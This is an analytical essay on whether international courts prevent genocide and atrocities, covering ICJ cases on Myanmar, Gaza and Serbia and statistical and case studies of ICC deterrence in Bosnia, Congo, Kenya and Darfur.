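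Deaths fell after the January order. Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, recorded about 257 a day up to the end of 2023, 164 a day in January before the order, and 116 a day over the next five weeks. But the decline had begun before the judges ruled, when Israel was already withdrawing some troops, and the war lasted until the ceasefire of October 2025. The ministry had counted about 26,000 dead by the day of the order. Regan's *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* gives a total of more than 74,000, so roughly two-thirds of the deaths were recorded after the order, though some of those people had died before it.

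The effect on aid is just as hard to isolate. Israel agreed to open more routes into Gaza in early April 2024, a week after the court's second order. In that week, an Israeli strike killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, and President Biden told the Israeli prime minister in a phone call that American policy would depend on how Israel responded. Israel announced the new routes within hours of the call, which suggests that American pressure mattered more than the court's order.

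South Africa's next written argument is due on 22 November 2027 and Israel's answer on 22 May 2029, according to the Mail & Guardian.

### The killing of the Rohingya

About 815,000 Rohingya lived in northern Rakhine State, in western Myanmar, before August 2017. Officials restricted their citizenship, travel, marriages and births, according to the law firm Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026). In October 2016 an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked the security forces, and the army's response drove tens of thousands of civilians into Bangladesh. On 25 August 2017 the group attacked at least 30 security posts, and the army began what it called clearance operations the same day.

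Soldiers separated men from their families and executed them, raped women, and burned villages. Some Buddhist civilians joined in. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) devotes most space to three villages, Min Gyi, Chut Pyin and Maung Nu. UN investigators reported that troops at Min Gyi trapped villagers against a river, shot the men, took women and girls into houses, raped them there and set the houses on fire. At least 10,000 people died across northern Rakhine, and the attackers wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026). More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The authorities then cleared many of the village sites, built security installations there and settled other communities on the land.

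Myanmar punished almost nobody. It convicted seven soldiers of executing ten men at the village of Inn Din but released them after less than a year. Two Reuters journalists who had uncovered the murders spent longer in prison than the soldiers.

The Gambia, a West African state with no direct connection to these events, sued Myanmar in November 2019 with the backing of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had suffered no injury. In 2022 the judges rejected one of Myanmar's four objections by fifteen votes to one and the others unanimously (Human Rights Watch, *World Court Rejects Myanmar Objections*, 2022). They held that every member of the Convention has an interest in seeing the others obey it. The ruling meant that a state could sue on behalf of a group with no state of its own, and South Africa's case against Israel rests on the same principle.

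### How the judges inferred intent

On 19 November 2026 the court held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It found three of the acts listed in the Convention: killing, causing serious physical or mental harm, and imposing measures to prevent births among the Rohingya. For the finding on births, the judges cited sexual violence that soldiers used to damage the Rohingya's will and ability to have children, according to the Israeli news site Davar's *בית הדין הבינלאומי לצדק בהאג* (2026).

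The Gambia failed to prove a further charge, that Myanmar had deliberately imposed conditions of life that would destroy the group physically. It also lost on incitement, by fourteen votes to one. The judges accepted that the army had run a coordinated network on Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya. They were not convinced that the people who wrote the posts intended the group's destruction, or that readers understood the posts as a call for it.

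The court applied the same tests as in the Serbian cases. No written order to destroy the Rohingya had surfaced, so the judges had to infer the army's aim from its conduct. They could find an intent to destroy only if no other inference was reasonable. They relied on witnesses, satellite images and reports by UN investigators, and drew inferences more freely where Myanmar had kept investigators out or held the relevant information itself.

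The judges then tested other possible aims against the evidence. Myanmar's main defence was counter-insurgency, but they found no sign that its troops had tried to tell civilians from fighters. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026) notes that Myanmar had argued earlier in the case that the army might have meant to deport the Rohingya. The court replied that soldiers had attacked people who were already fleeing and had used extreme violence against children. It also considered whether the aim was collective punishment, but the presiding judge, Iwasawa Yuji, said in court that the violence "went well beyond what would be required to punish the population".

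Destroying the Rohingya need not have been the army's only aim. The judges accepted that a commander can want both to defeat insurgents and to destroy the people they come from. Proof of a military purpose therefore doesn't defeat a charge of genocide, provided the evidence as a whole makes sense only if there was also an intent to destroy.

The six dissenters accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed grave abuses, but argued that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation. They said the majority had weakened the test by adding up background material such as discriminatory laws, hate speech and earlier operations. Their objection to the background material has merit, because a government that wants to expel a minority will probably also discriminate against it, spread hatred of it, burn its villages and give its land to others. Evidence helps to choose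 between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other, and most of this evidence fits both. The majority's best evidence is the violence against children and against people on the road to Bangladesh, but this could also fit expulsion, because terror discourages refugees from returning. The 10,000 deaths amount to a little over 1% of the 815,000 Rohingya in the area, and most of the rest escaped.

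How much the survivors matter depends on what it means to destroy a group. In the Serbian cases the court required an intent to destroy the group physically or biologically. *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (Opinio Juris, 2026) describes how many scholars have since criticized that reading. Under it, the dissent would be hard to answer. But in 2026 the majority held that a group's destruction is not confined to the death of its members. The perpetrators must still have committed an act listed in the Convention, so wrecking mosques or banning a language would not be enough. Soldiers who kill some of a people, rape many others, scatter the rest and build over their villages may have destroyed the group even though most of its members are alive.

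Yuval Shany, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, accepts that the formal standard has not changed, but told Weiss (2026), in *'Completely incoherent'*, that "it has become easier to prove genocide." That could help South Africa's case against Israel, though it does not settle it. In *Myanmar Genocide Ruling Challenges Israel's Defence of Its War in Gaza* (2026), the Canadian scholar Mark Kersten expects the judges to examine conditions of life in Gaza much more closely than they did in Rakhine. The dispute in Gaza is over food, fuel and water.

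### What the court ordered and how Myanmar responded

In 2007, in Bosnia's case, the court declared Serbia in breach and ordered it to hand over suspects. Verfassungsblog's *Remedies as the Real Test in The Gambia v Myanmar* (2026) warned before the new judgment that the court might again stop at declarations. The court went further and ordered Myanmar to investigate and punish those responsible, pass the laws that Article V requires, give guarantees against repetition, let the Rohingya return safely, and restore or replace their property. Myanmar must also pay compensation for whatever it cannot restore, in an amount the judges will set later, and report on its progress within two years.

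Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the army in 2017 and is now Myanmar's president, responded to the ruling at a meeting on 25 November. State media quoted him as saying that Myanmar "would not comply with requirements it considered inappropriate", according to an Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times, *Myanmar will not comply with 'inappropriate' parts of genocide ruling* (2026). He did not specify which requirements he meant.

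The Gambia can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the Council has never used this power (Human Rights Watch, 2026). When Nicaragua asked it to enforce a judgment against the United States in 1986, the United States vetoed the resolution. China holds a veto and is one of Myanmar's few remaining partners. The Chinese judge voted for Myanmar on every count but one, according to Outlook India's *Myanmar Calls ICJ Genocide Ruling 'Unfair'*.

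Myanmar could not carry out the whole judgment even if it wanted to. The Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group fighting the government, controls most of Rakhine, including the border that refugees would have to cross. Human Rights Watch accuses the group of forced labour, arbitrary detention and war crimes against the Rohingya. Because the Arakan Army is not a state, nobody can sue it under the Convention.

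### Orders and judgments as prevention

Every final judgment has come long after the killing.

| Case | Main killing | First provisional measures | Final judgment | Time from killing to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia v. Serbia | July 1995 | 19 days after filing | February 2007 | 11½ years |
| Croatia v. Serbia | Autumn 1991 | None requested | February 2015 | 23 years |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar | August and September 2017 | 73 days after filing | November 2026 | 9 years |
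| South Africa v. Israel | From October 2023 | 28 days after filing | Pending | At least 5½ years |

Ukraine's case does not fit the table because Ukraine is not accusing Russia of genocide. The 5½ years for South Africa's case run until Israel's last written argument in 2029. Myanmar's last written argument was due at the end of 2024, and the judgment followed nearly two years later. At that pace, the judges would rule on Gaza in the spring of 2031.

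A final judgment therefore comes too late to help the people whose deaths are in dispute. Provisional measures could help, because the court can issue them while there is still time to act. The court issued its April 1993 order 27 months before Srebrenica, but lawyers then disagreed about whether such orders were binding, and the court did not settle that they were until 2001. The 2022 order was binding but did not stop Russia, and deaths in Gaza began to fall before the 2024 order.

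Myanmar offers the strongest support for the view that provisional measures work. In January 2020 the court ordered it to prevent genocidal acts, restrain its army, preserve evidence and report regularly. Burma Campaign UK's *International Court of Justice* reproduces the terms. UN investigators had warned that the Rohingya still in the country faced a serious risk of genocide. The Los Angeles Times' *'A great victory for the Rohingya'* (2020) reported that Payam Akhavan, a lawyer for The Gambia, predicted the order would deter further atrocities. That April Myanmar's president instructed officials and soldiers not to commit genocide or destroy evidence, and no massacre on the scale of 2017 followed.

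There are other explanations for the lull. The army had already driven out most of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine, and after its coup of February 2021 it was fighting rebels across much of the country. The judges found in 2026 that Myanmar had failed to preserve evidence, which was the simplest part of the order. Human Rights Watch reports that when war returned to Rakhine in late 2023, both the army and the Arakan Army killed Rohingya civilians, burned their homes and forced them to fight. The order may have made the army more careful for three years, but the lull could also have come from reduced fighting in Rakhine.

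Defenders of the Convention reply that judgments mostly influence other people, later on. Serbia offers some support for this. In 2010 its parliament condemned the crime at Srebrenica in the terms of the court's judgment and apologised that Serbia had not done more to prevent it, although the deputies avoided the word genocide. Serbia arrested Mladić in 2011, four years after the judges had told it to, but probably more because the European Union had made his arrest a condition of progress towards membership.

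The effect on allies and suppliers is easier to trace. In February 2024 the Japanese company Itochu ended a partnership with the Israeli arms maker Elbit, citing the court's January order. The regional government of Wallonia, in Belgium, cited the same order when it suspended export licences for gunpowder to Israel. Neither decision could have changed the course of the war, but both Itochu and Wallonia acted on an order that Israel disputed. After the Myanmar judgment Britain imposed sanctions on five senior officers and announced plans to restrict supplies of aviation fuel to Myanmar, according to Head Topics' *Myanmar's Min Aung Hlaing says junta will not fully comply*. The army's air strikes depend on that fuel, so restricting it could save lives if other suppliers don't fill the gap.

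The judgment may also constrain governments that took no part in the killing. In 2023 Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain jointly urged the court to read the definition of genocide broadly in the Myanmar case, as The Conversation's *What is genocide* describes. Intervening in this way binds a state to the court's interpretation of the points it raises. Each of the six also has a duty to prevent genocide, in proportion to its influence, wherever it has allies or sells arms.

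Reparations are the least tested part of this argument. In 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its conduct in the 1998–2003 war, and Uganda began paying that September in yearly instalments of $65 million. That case did not involve the Genocide Convention, and by then Uganda wanted Congo's cooperation against a rebel group that threatened both countries. The 1.2 million Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh have no comparable leverage over Myanmar's government.

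## Statistical studies of whether international prosecutions deter

International criminal courts can send individuals to prison, which the International Court of Justice cannot do, and political scientists have tried to measure whether the threat of prison reduces killing. In the main studies, governments kill fewer civilians after they join the International Criminal Court (ICC), and fewer civilians die in a country once the court's prosecutor is investigating there. It is much harder to show that the court caused these declines.

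### The deterrence inequality

A leader who weighs costs against benefits will refrain from an atrocity only if

chance of punishment × cost of punishment > gain from the atrocity

A head of government facing an international court will be punished only if he loses power, is then arrested, and is convicted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president puts his chance of losing power at 20%, of being arrested after that at 30%, and of being convicted once arrested at 60%. His chance of punishment is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 3.6%. If a conviction means 25 years in prison, the expected punishment is 0.9 years, or about eleven months. He will refrain from a massacre only if it is worth less to him than eleven months of freedom. A massacre that he expects to keep him in office for another decade is worth far more, and it also reduces the expected punishment by making him less likely to lose power.

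Ku and Nzelibe (2006), in *Do International Criminal Tribunals Deter or Exacerbate Humanitarian Atrocities?*, argued that the threat of international prosecution adds almost nothing to the dangers that likely perpetrators already face. They traced what happened to people who took part in African coups and coup plots between 1955 and 2003, a group they considered likely to commit atrocities. Of these people, 28% were executed or murdered, 22% went into exile or prison, and 16% were under arrest when the record ended. International courts cannot impose the death penalty, and Ku and Nzelibe reasoned that people who had accepted these risks would be unlikely to change course over a small additional chance of prison. Cronin-Furman (2013), in *Managing expectations*, was also sceptical, because the International Criminal Court rarely captures anyone and its penalties are mild compared with the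 dangers perpetrators already face.

The coup figures are weaker evidence than they look. When several plotters met different fates, Ku and Nzelibe recorded only the worst, so a plot in which one officer out of twenty was shot counts as a death. More importantly, these men died for trying to seize power rather than for killing civilians. A danger that a leader faces whether or not he commits an atrocity gives him no reason to avoid one, so only the extra punishment for the atrocity belongs in the inequality. The figures do suggest that people who enter politics in unstable countries are unusually tolerant of risk, which makes them hard to deter.

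Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, accept that the risk of prison is small but argue that sceptics leave out much of the punishment. A leader whom the court accuses may lose foreign aid, allies and support at home without standing trial. They call the deterrent effect of such losses social deterrence. If the president in the example also sees a 50% chance of losing aid that he values as much as two years of freedom, his expected punishment rises by a year, which more than doubles it. If Jo and Simmons are right, the court should have most influence over governments that depend on donors and rebels who want foreign recognition.

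### Governments and rebels, 1989 to 2011

Jo and Simmons tested whether the International Criminal Court deters the killing of civilians, using data on 101 states that had experienced a civil war since 1945 and on 264 rebel groups. They used Uppsala's yearly counts of civilians killed in one-sided violence by each government and each rebel group. Excluding Rwanda in 1994, the average government killed 34 civilians a year and the average rebel group 83. By the end of the study period, 52 of the states had joined the court.

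They looked at three things that might make prosecution more likely: ICC membership, the ICC prosecutor's activity, and national laws against international crimes. They measured the prosecutor's activity as the three-year average number of preliminary examinations, investigations and arrest warrants. Their model for governments controls for whether a civil war was under way, how democratic the country was, how well its legal system worked, and how many civilians rebels had killed.

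All three were associated with less killing by governments. For every 100 civilians killed by a government outside the court, the model predicts 53 for a similar government that had joined. The margin of error runs from about 32 to 89, so the reduction could be anywhere from modest to very large. The pattern also fits social deterrence. Membership was associated with a larger reduction where a government received more aid, and with little reduction where it received none. Growth in the number of human rights organisations was associated with less killing in member states, but there was almost no such association elsewhere.

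Jo and Simmons (2017) revised their results for rebels after Michael Broache, a political scientist at the University of Tampa, discovered duplicate observations in the rebel data. Their correction, published under the article's original title, removed the duplicates and reduced the number of observations from 2,196 to 1,396. Duplicates make a result look more certain than it is because the model counts the same year of the same war twice.

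| Change | Killing by governments | Killing by rebels, 2016 version | Killing by rebels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country belongs to the ICC | 47% lower | No clear difference | 71% higher |
| One more ICC action a year | 43% lower | 17% lower | 11% lower, marginally significant |
| National law one step stronger | 39% lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |

These percentages come from the models' coefficients, which are on a logarithmic scale. The corrected coefficient for membership is 0.534, and e^0.534 is about 1.7, so rebels in member states killed about 1.7 times as many civilians as similar rebels elsewhere. The coefficient for ICC actions is −0.113, and e^−0.113 is about 0.89, which is a decrease of 11%. The error did not affect the results for governments. *Running numbers on ICC deterrence*, a popular summary by the same researchers on OpenGlobalRights, describes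 rebels as "strongly deterred when investigations begin", but the corrected estimate is too small and too uncertain to support that.

Jo and Simmons acknowledge that more rebel killing in member states is the opposite of what deterrence would produce. The data fit two possible explanations. Some governments may join because they already face a brutal rebellion and want the court to prosecute its leaders, so that the violence leads to membership rather than the reverse. Alternatively, rebels who expect prosecution may have less to lose.

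A selection effect could equally explain the good results for governments. *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (Simmons and Danner 2010) examines which states join the court. Peaceful countries with little to fear from it joined readily, but so did autocracies that had recently fought a civil war, and they were more likely to join than democracies with a similar history. Simmons and Danner argue that such a government wants to convince its enemies that it will stop committing atrocities, and that joining makes the promise more believable because breaking it could lead to prosecution. If so, the government has often decided to reduce the violence before it joins. Membership may help it keep to that decision, but some of the fall in killing would have happened anyway.

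Jo and Simmons tried to account for this by comparing members with similar non-members, a method called matching, and by adding measures of each government's past willingness to hold trials, accept peacekeepers or grant amnesties. The results barely changed. But matching works only on recorded characteristics, as they concede, and no dataset records when a president privately decided to wind down a war.

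### Investigations, trials and sentences

*International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* (2024), by the political scientist Geoff Dancy, uses nine more years of data and a different comparison. It covers all countries from 1989 to 2020 and compares each country with itself at other times. This removes the effect of permanent differences between peaceful and violent countries, but not the effect of changes over time. Dancy also separated the stages of a prosecution to find out which of them matters.

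Dancy wanted to distinguish deterrence from the expressive effect of public condemnation. Investigations and trials raise the chance of punishment, so killing should fall when they begin if fear of punishment is a deterrent. Sentences come years later, when anyone watching has already seen the arrests, and criminologists have found that offenders respond much more to the likelihood of punishment than to its length. Dancy therefore treats sentences mainly as public condemnation. If killing falls as sentences accumulate, after controlling for the number of trials, he attributes the fall to that condemnation.

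He ran the comparison three times, counting court activity for each country, then for its region, and then for the world. The figures show how many more or fewer civilians died in one-sided violence per country per year. For trials and sentences, the figures correspond to a one-unit rise in his measures.

| Court activity | In the same country | In the region | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC investigation | 370 fewer | 8 fewer, marginally significant | No clear difference |
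| Active ad hoc or hybrid tribunal | 165 more | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Trials begun so far | 109 fewer | No clear difference | 65 more |
| Sentences so far | 65 fewer | 27 fewer | 58 fewer |

A hybrid tribunal, such as the Special Court for Sierra Leone, combines national and international judges. Only criminal sentences are associated with fewer deaths in every column of the table. Dancy concludes that fear of prosecution may restrain people in the country under investigation, but that condemnation also has an influence elsewhere.

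The investigation estimate is the most striking, and it depends heavily on timing. Dancy rightly left out Rwanda in 1994, because the Security Council created the Rwanda tribunal just after the genocide, and including that year would have made the tribunal appear to save an enormous number of lives. Other countries have the same problem on a smaller scale, because the ICC's prosecutor usually intervenes after the worst violence is over. Kenya's election violence ended in February 2008, and the court's investigation began in March 2010. In Georgia, the court opened an investigation in 2016 into a five-day war in August 2008.

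Massacres in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1996, six years before the ICC opened, could plausibly account for a large part of the court's apparent effect. Eck and Hultman attribute 30,110 civilian deaths there that year to a single rebel alliance, and the ICC investigation began in 2004. If Dancy's data contain a similar figure, the massacres raise Congo's average for the fifteen years before the investigation by about 2,000 deaths a year. Averaged across the dozen or so countries that had come under investigation by 2020, that increase would account for roughly 170 of the 370 deaths, though Dancy's control variables would change the exact share.

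Timing may also explain why the ad hoc tribunals look harmful. The Security Council set up the Yugoslavia tribunal during the war, two years before the Srebrenica massacre. More atrocities will tend to follow the creation of a tribunal during a war than the creation of one afterward, even if neither tribunal has any effect.

The worldwide results are weaker still. Dancy's model has 5,409 observations, but every country gets the same worldwide number of trials and sentences in a given year, so there are only 32 different values, one for each year. Anything else that changed in a similar way over those years, such as the number of peacekeepers or the end of particular wars, could produce the same result. Trials and sentences also rise together, because trials lead to sentences. When two measures move almost in step, a regression often gives them large effects in opposite directions, and here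 trials are associated with 65 more deaths and sentences with 58 fewer. Dancy attributes the difference between accumulated trials and accumulated sentences to the symbolic force of sentencing, but the overlap between the two series is a simpler explanation.

The size of the sentencing effect is also hard to interpret, so its direction is more informative. Dancy scores each sentence from one point (less than a year) to six (life). If each point meant 65 fewer deaths, a single life sentence would prevent 390 deaths in that country every year from then on, which is implausible. He puts the number of trials on a logarithmic scale and may have done the same with sentences, though he does not say so in the chapter.

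Even a reliable link between sentences and killing would not rule out deterrence. The probability of conviction is one of the three probabilities in the inequality, and a commander learns something about it when a trial ends. The ICC has acquitted prominent defendants, including the former Ivorian president Laurent Gbagbo in 2019, so nobody can assume that an arrest will lead to a sentence. Dancy replies that sentences arrive too late to affect anyone's calculations. This is more convincing for people in the same war than for those in later wars, because a rebel leader who starts fighting in 2015 can look up how earlier trials ended.

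Events since 2020 are hard to reconcile with a strong worldwide expressive effect. The cumulative number of sentences can only rise, so under Dancy's theory its influence should have grown, other things being equal. Yet one-sided violence surged in 2025. Other causes could have outweighed the courts' influence, but that influence would then be too small to protect civilians from a single paramilitary force in Darfur.

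### Daily data and other crimes

With yearly data, researchers cannot separate the effect of a court's announcement from the effects of other events that year. Courtney Hillebrecht's 2016 study of Libya partly avoided this problem by using daily data. According to Dancy, she found that the warring parties behaved better immediately after the ICC issued statements and arrest warrants. A slow trend such as democratisation is unlikely to cause a change within days. But NATO was bombing Libyan government forces for most of that period, and an improvement lasting a few days may only postpone violence. James Meernik used the same database and found that deadly repression of human rights protests had increased over time in several countries under investigation.

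Studies that look beyond killing give mixed results. *In the Shadow of the International Criminal Court* (Appel 2018) argues that an investigation burdens a government throughout, well before any verdict, and that this deters human rights abuses. But Broache and Kore (2023) report that ICC interventions may increase sexual violence by government forces. Dancy points out that they offer no general explanation. Some of the increase could come from better reporting, since investigators and journalists who arrive with the court may record rapes that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Better reporting would also hide a reduction in killing, although killings are easier to count.

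Researchers also disagree about whom the court deters. Jo and Simmons found a stronger effect on governments than on rebels. In a 2023 study of African civil wars, Jacqueline McAllister found possible deterrence only among rebels, which she attributes to rebels having been easier to arrest. Both results fit the inequality, because a government has more aid and reputation to lose, while a rebel is more likely to be jailed. But if membership and investigations had a large and consistent effect, studies using different samples should at least agree on whether it is stronger for governments or rebels.

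### Longer wars and the loss of exile

A court that reduces killing in each year of a war could still increase the total number of deaths if it makes the war last longer. In a 2017 study of civil wars, Alyssa Prorok found that a war was less likely to end when the ICC became actively involved, provided its leaders faced a relatively low risk of punishment at home. This condition makes sense because an arrest warrant takes away the option of a safe retirement from a leader who had one, whereas a leader who expects his rivals to kill him if he stops fighting has no safe way out even without a court.

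Jo and Simmons think the court's critics contradict themselves by calling it too weak to deter crimes yet frightening enough to prolong wars. Under the inequality, both could be true. When the president in the earlier example is deciding whether to order a massacre, he sees a 20% chance of losing power, and his expected sentence is eleven months. At the peace talks, mediators ask him to give up power. Agreeing would raise his chance of losing it to 100%, which would make his chance of punishment five times as high, up from 3.6% to 18%, and increase his expected sentence to four and a half years.

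Exile used to offer a way round this, because a dictator who had lost could fly to a friendly country and the war could end without a final battle. In a 2018 study of leaders' decisions to flee, Daniel Krcmaric argued that international prosecution has made exile much less safe for leaders who presided over atrocities, which gives them a reason to stay and fight. Other leaders can still leave. The loss of exile may lead to more deaths once atrocities have begun, but it may also prevent some atrocities. Michael Gilligan's theoretical model, which Jo and Simmons cite, predicts that a leader who knows he will have nowhere to go may commit fewer atrocities in the first place.

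Even a small delay in ending a war can cancel the benefit of reduced killing. An 11% reduction in yearly killing, the corrected estimate for rebels, is cancelled if the war lasts 12% longer, which is about seven months for a war that would have lasted five years. If the reduction is 47%, as Jo and Simmons estimate for governments that join, the war would have to last almost 90% longer. None of the studies combines the two effects. Prorok studies active involvement by the court, while Jo and Simmons's result for governments mainly concerns membership, so subtracting one effect from the other would not show how many lives the court has saved.

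Dancy counted 71 new civil conflicts in ICC member states between 1998 and 2020 and 136 in other states. A new conflict began in 3.3% of the years that countries spent as members and in 6.1% of the years they spent outside. The selection effect alone could explain this gap, so the comparison cannot show whether prosecutions deter. Dancy notes that so complex a pattern needs much closer study.

### What regressions can establish

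The regressions show that governments that have joined the ICC kill fewer civilians than otherwise similar governments that have not, at least up to 2011 and among countries with a history of civil war. This is some evidence against the claim that membership commonly drives governments to kill more. Because the member governments chose to join, the result is not evidence that persuading another government to join would reduce killing by 47%. The corrected data do not support the idea that membership protects civilians from rebels.

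More data of the same kind would be of limited help. The samples contain thousands of country-years, but only about a dozen countries had come under ICC investigation by 2020, so one massacre can shift the average for the whole group. Many of these countries were also receiving peacekeepers, sanctions or mediators at the same time. A model can separate the effects of investigations from those of the other measures only if enough countries received one without the others.

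Uppsala's figures for one-sided violence exclude deaths from bombardment and in government prisons, which also limits all the studies that use them. If a general who fears prosecution stops shooting villagers and starts shelling their towns, deterrence will appear to have worked, even if just as many people die. A study could check for this by testing whether battle-related deaths or deaths in detention rise when one-sided violence falls. Jo and Simmons controlled for battle deaths and found similar results, but that does not test whether killing moved from one category to the other.

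The yearly figures also cannot separate the effect of fearing punishment from the effect of removing perpetrators, because Jo and Simmons' measure of court activity combines examinations, investigations and warrants and leaves out arrests. Secret warrants offer a better test, because a warrant cannot deter a commander who does not know about it. If his behaviour changed when the court made the warrant public, and not when the judges signed it, that would suggest that he feared punishment. There are too few such cases for a regression, and testing the idea would require a record of what individual commanders knew and when.

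## Case studies of armed groups and leaders under prosecution

Some researchers use interviews, orders and trial records to study whether commanders knew of a court, thought it could reach them and had control of their troops, which death counts cannot show. Most of this evidence comes from the former Yugoslavia and from African countries where the ICC has investigated. Leaders usually knew of the court, but few feared it before arrests began, and some who did fear it hid their crimes instead of stopping them.

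### The Yugoslav tribunal, 1993 to 2001

The Yugoslavia tribunal covered wars that were still going on. In *Deterring Wartime Atrocities*, McAllister (2019) argues that such a tribunal is most likely to deter an armed group when three conditions are all met. Its prosecutors need states that will supply evidence and make arrests. The group must depend on a liberal constituency, meaning governments, donors or voters who would abandon it over atrocities. It must also have a centralised command, because a leader who fears prosecution can't stop the killing if his fighters ignore him. Her abstract on Women Also Know Stuff, a directory of women scholars, describes a study of 14 armed groups based on hundreds of interviews.

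In The International Security Podcast's *Deterring Wartime Atrocities and the Yugoslav Tribunal* (2020), McAllister says she found deterrence in Macedonia but not in Croatia, Bosnia or Kosovo. Macedonia's government fought ethnic Albanian rebels for several months in 2001. Tribunal staff arrived early, with NATO's support, and both sides wanted Western backing. McAllister thinks some combatants would have committed crimes there if they had not feared prosecution.

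In Bosnia the tribunal was known but weak. It had no working chief prosecutor until August 1994, and it issued its first indictment that November, against a prison camp commander. In April 1995 the prosecutor publicly named the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić and his general, Ratko Mladić, as suspects. Less than three months later their forces carried out the Srebrenica massacre. The two men knew the tribunal was investigating them, but no foreign army in Bosnia was arresting anyone on its behalf.

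NATO troops in Bosnia began making arrests in the summer of 1997. Wesley Clark, who then commanded NATO forces in Europe, said on the podcast that "everything changed" and that mid-level suspects began to take NATO seriously. Yet in 1998 and 1999 Serbian forces killed thousands of ethnic Albanian civilians in Kosovo. Serb veterans told McAllister that they knew of the tribunal but felt untouchable as long as they stayed inside what remained of Yugoslavia, where NATO was making no arrests. They were wrong in the long run, since all 161 people the tribunal indicted either came before it or died, according to Human Rights Watch (2018). But their belief was reasonable in early 1999, and deterrence depends on what a commander believes when he gives the order.

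The Macedonian result is harder to interpret. A group that needs Western support has reason to avoid massacres even without a court, so McAllister's second condition could itself explain the restraint. The war was also short and small, as she acknowledges, and both sides still committed some atrocities. Because deterrence appeared in only one of the four conflicts, nobody can tell how much the tribunal added to the pressure from NATO and the European Union.

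### Ntaganda and the M23 in eastern Congo

The warrant for the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda offers a rare chance to compare the effects of a secret warrant with those of a public one. ICC judges issued it secretly in August 2006, for crimes in the Ituri region in 2002 and 2003, and made it public in April 2008. By then he was military chief of the CNDP, a rebel group in North Kivu. Publicizing the warrant did not restrain him. In November 2008 his fighters killed about 150 people in the town of Kiwanja, and the next year the Congolese government made him a general in its army.

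In a 2016 study that drew on interviews with former fighters, Michael Broache followed the CNDP and its successor, the M23, through each stage of the ICC's work. He found that the early stages had little effect. The March 2012 conviction of Thomas Lubanga, Bosco Ntaganda's former superior in Ituri, coincided with more violence. The conviction renewed foreign pressure on Congo to arrest Ntaganda, who within weeks joined the mutiny that became the M23. In March 2013 Ntaganda walked into the US embassy in Rwanda and asked to go to The Hague, and the M23's abuses declined.

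Neither change has a single cause. The mutineers also objected to government plans to move them away from North Kivu, where they had money and allies. Ntaganda surrendered just after losing a fight with a rival M23 faction, so custody in The Hague may have been his safest option. That same month, the UN Security Council authorised a brigade to attack armed groups.

In the working paper *Justice v. The Terminator*, Jo, Simmons and Park argue that a warrant works mainly through a group's backers, because it gives other governments grounds to press the sponsor of the man it names. A group with secure money and weapons can ignore this pressure, while one that is losing support may have to surrender or win over local people. The M23 reduced its violence only once Rwanda, its main sponsor, cut back its support for the group. The United States and the European Union had cut aid to Rwanda, but they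 could have done so without a warrant. Comparison with other groups helps little, because only six of the 385 in the dataset had a member under an ICC warrant, and the M23 is missing from the statistical analysis for lack of data.

Ntaganda's removal had no lasting effect on the M23 either. The group resumed fighting in late 2021 with Rwandan support and captured Goma in January 2025, while he was serving a 30-year sentence. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the ICC's first Congo investigation led to cases against six people, all leaders of armed groups, and to three convictions. The organization has repeatedly urged the prosecutor to look at senior officials in Congo, Rwanda and Uganda as well. The prosecutor himself says that international courts have failed to stop three decades of atrocities in Congo (The Standard, *ICC prosecutor says decades of DR Congo atrocities require special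 court*).

### Kenya's calmer election

About 1,100 Kenyans died in violence after the December 2007 election, before mediators arranged a power-sharing government. Three years later the ICC's prosecutor named six suspects, including Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, whom he accused of organising violence on opposite sides. The two men ran together in the March 2013 election and won, and far fewer people died than after the previous one.

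In *Unpacking the Deterrent Effect of the International Criminal Court*, Dutton and Alleblas asked former officials, journalists, academics and activists in Nairobi in 2015 whether the court had had a deterrent effect. They concluded that the effect depended on how far the court's intervention had progressed, the country and the suspects. Asaala (2023), in *The Deterrence Effect of the International Criminal Court*, also examined the Kenyan cases stage by stage, from the preliminary examination to their dismissal.

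Kenya had changed in other ways by 2013. It had a new constitution and a more trusted supreme court, where the losing candidate could take his complaint. Police were deployed in large numbers, and newspapers and broadcasters avoided inflammatory reporting. Most importantly, the Kikuyu and Kalenjin communities, which had fought each other in the Rift Valley in 2008, were voting for the same ticket.

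The ICC may have contributed to that alliance, since the charges gave Kenyatta and Ruto a common enemy and a reason to want control of the state. If so, it helped keep the peace without deterring anyone. In OpenGlobalRights' *The ICC's deterrent impact*, Dancy doubts that anyone can settle what would have happened without the court. The cases against both men had collapsed by April 2016, and dozens of people died around the 2017 election, many of them shot by police. Those deaths are consistent with the view that fear of the ICC had faded, but also with a bitter dispute over a result that the supreme court annulled.

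### Darfur, 2003 to 2026

The UN Security Council referred Darfur to the ICC in March 2005, so armed men there have had two decades to learn about the court. After rebels attacked government posts in Darfur in 2003, Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, armed Arab militias known as the Janjaweed, who burned villages and killed members of the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa peoples. The UN later put the death toll at about 300,000, mostly from hunger and disease. The worst of the killing had passed before the referral, so the lower toll in later years is weak evidence of deterrence.

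The International Criminal Court (ICC) issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in March 2009 and added genocide to the charges in 2010. He responded to the first warrant by expelling 13 foreign aid organisations. He won two more elections and visited several ICC member states, including Kenya and South Africa, which did not arrest him. The Sudanese army overthrew him in 2019, after months of domestic protests, but never sent him to The Hague.

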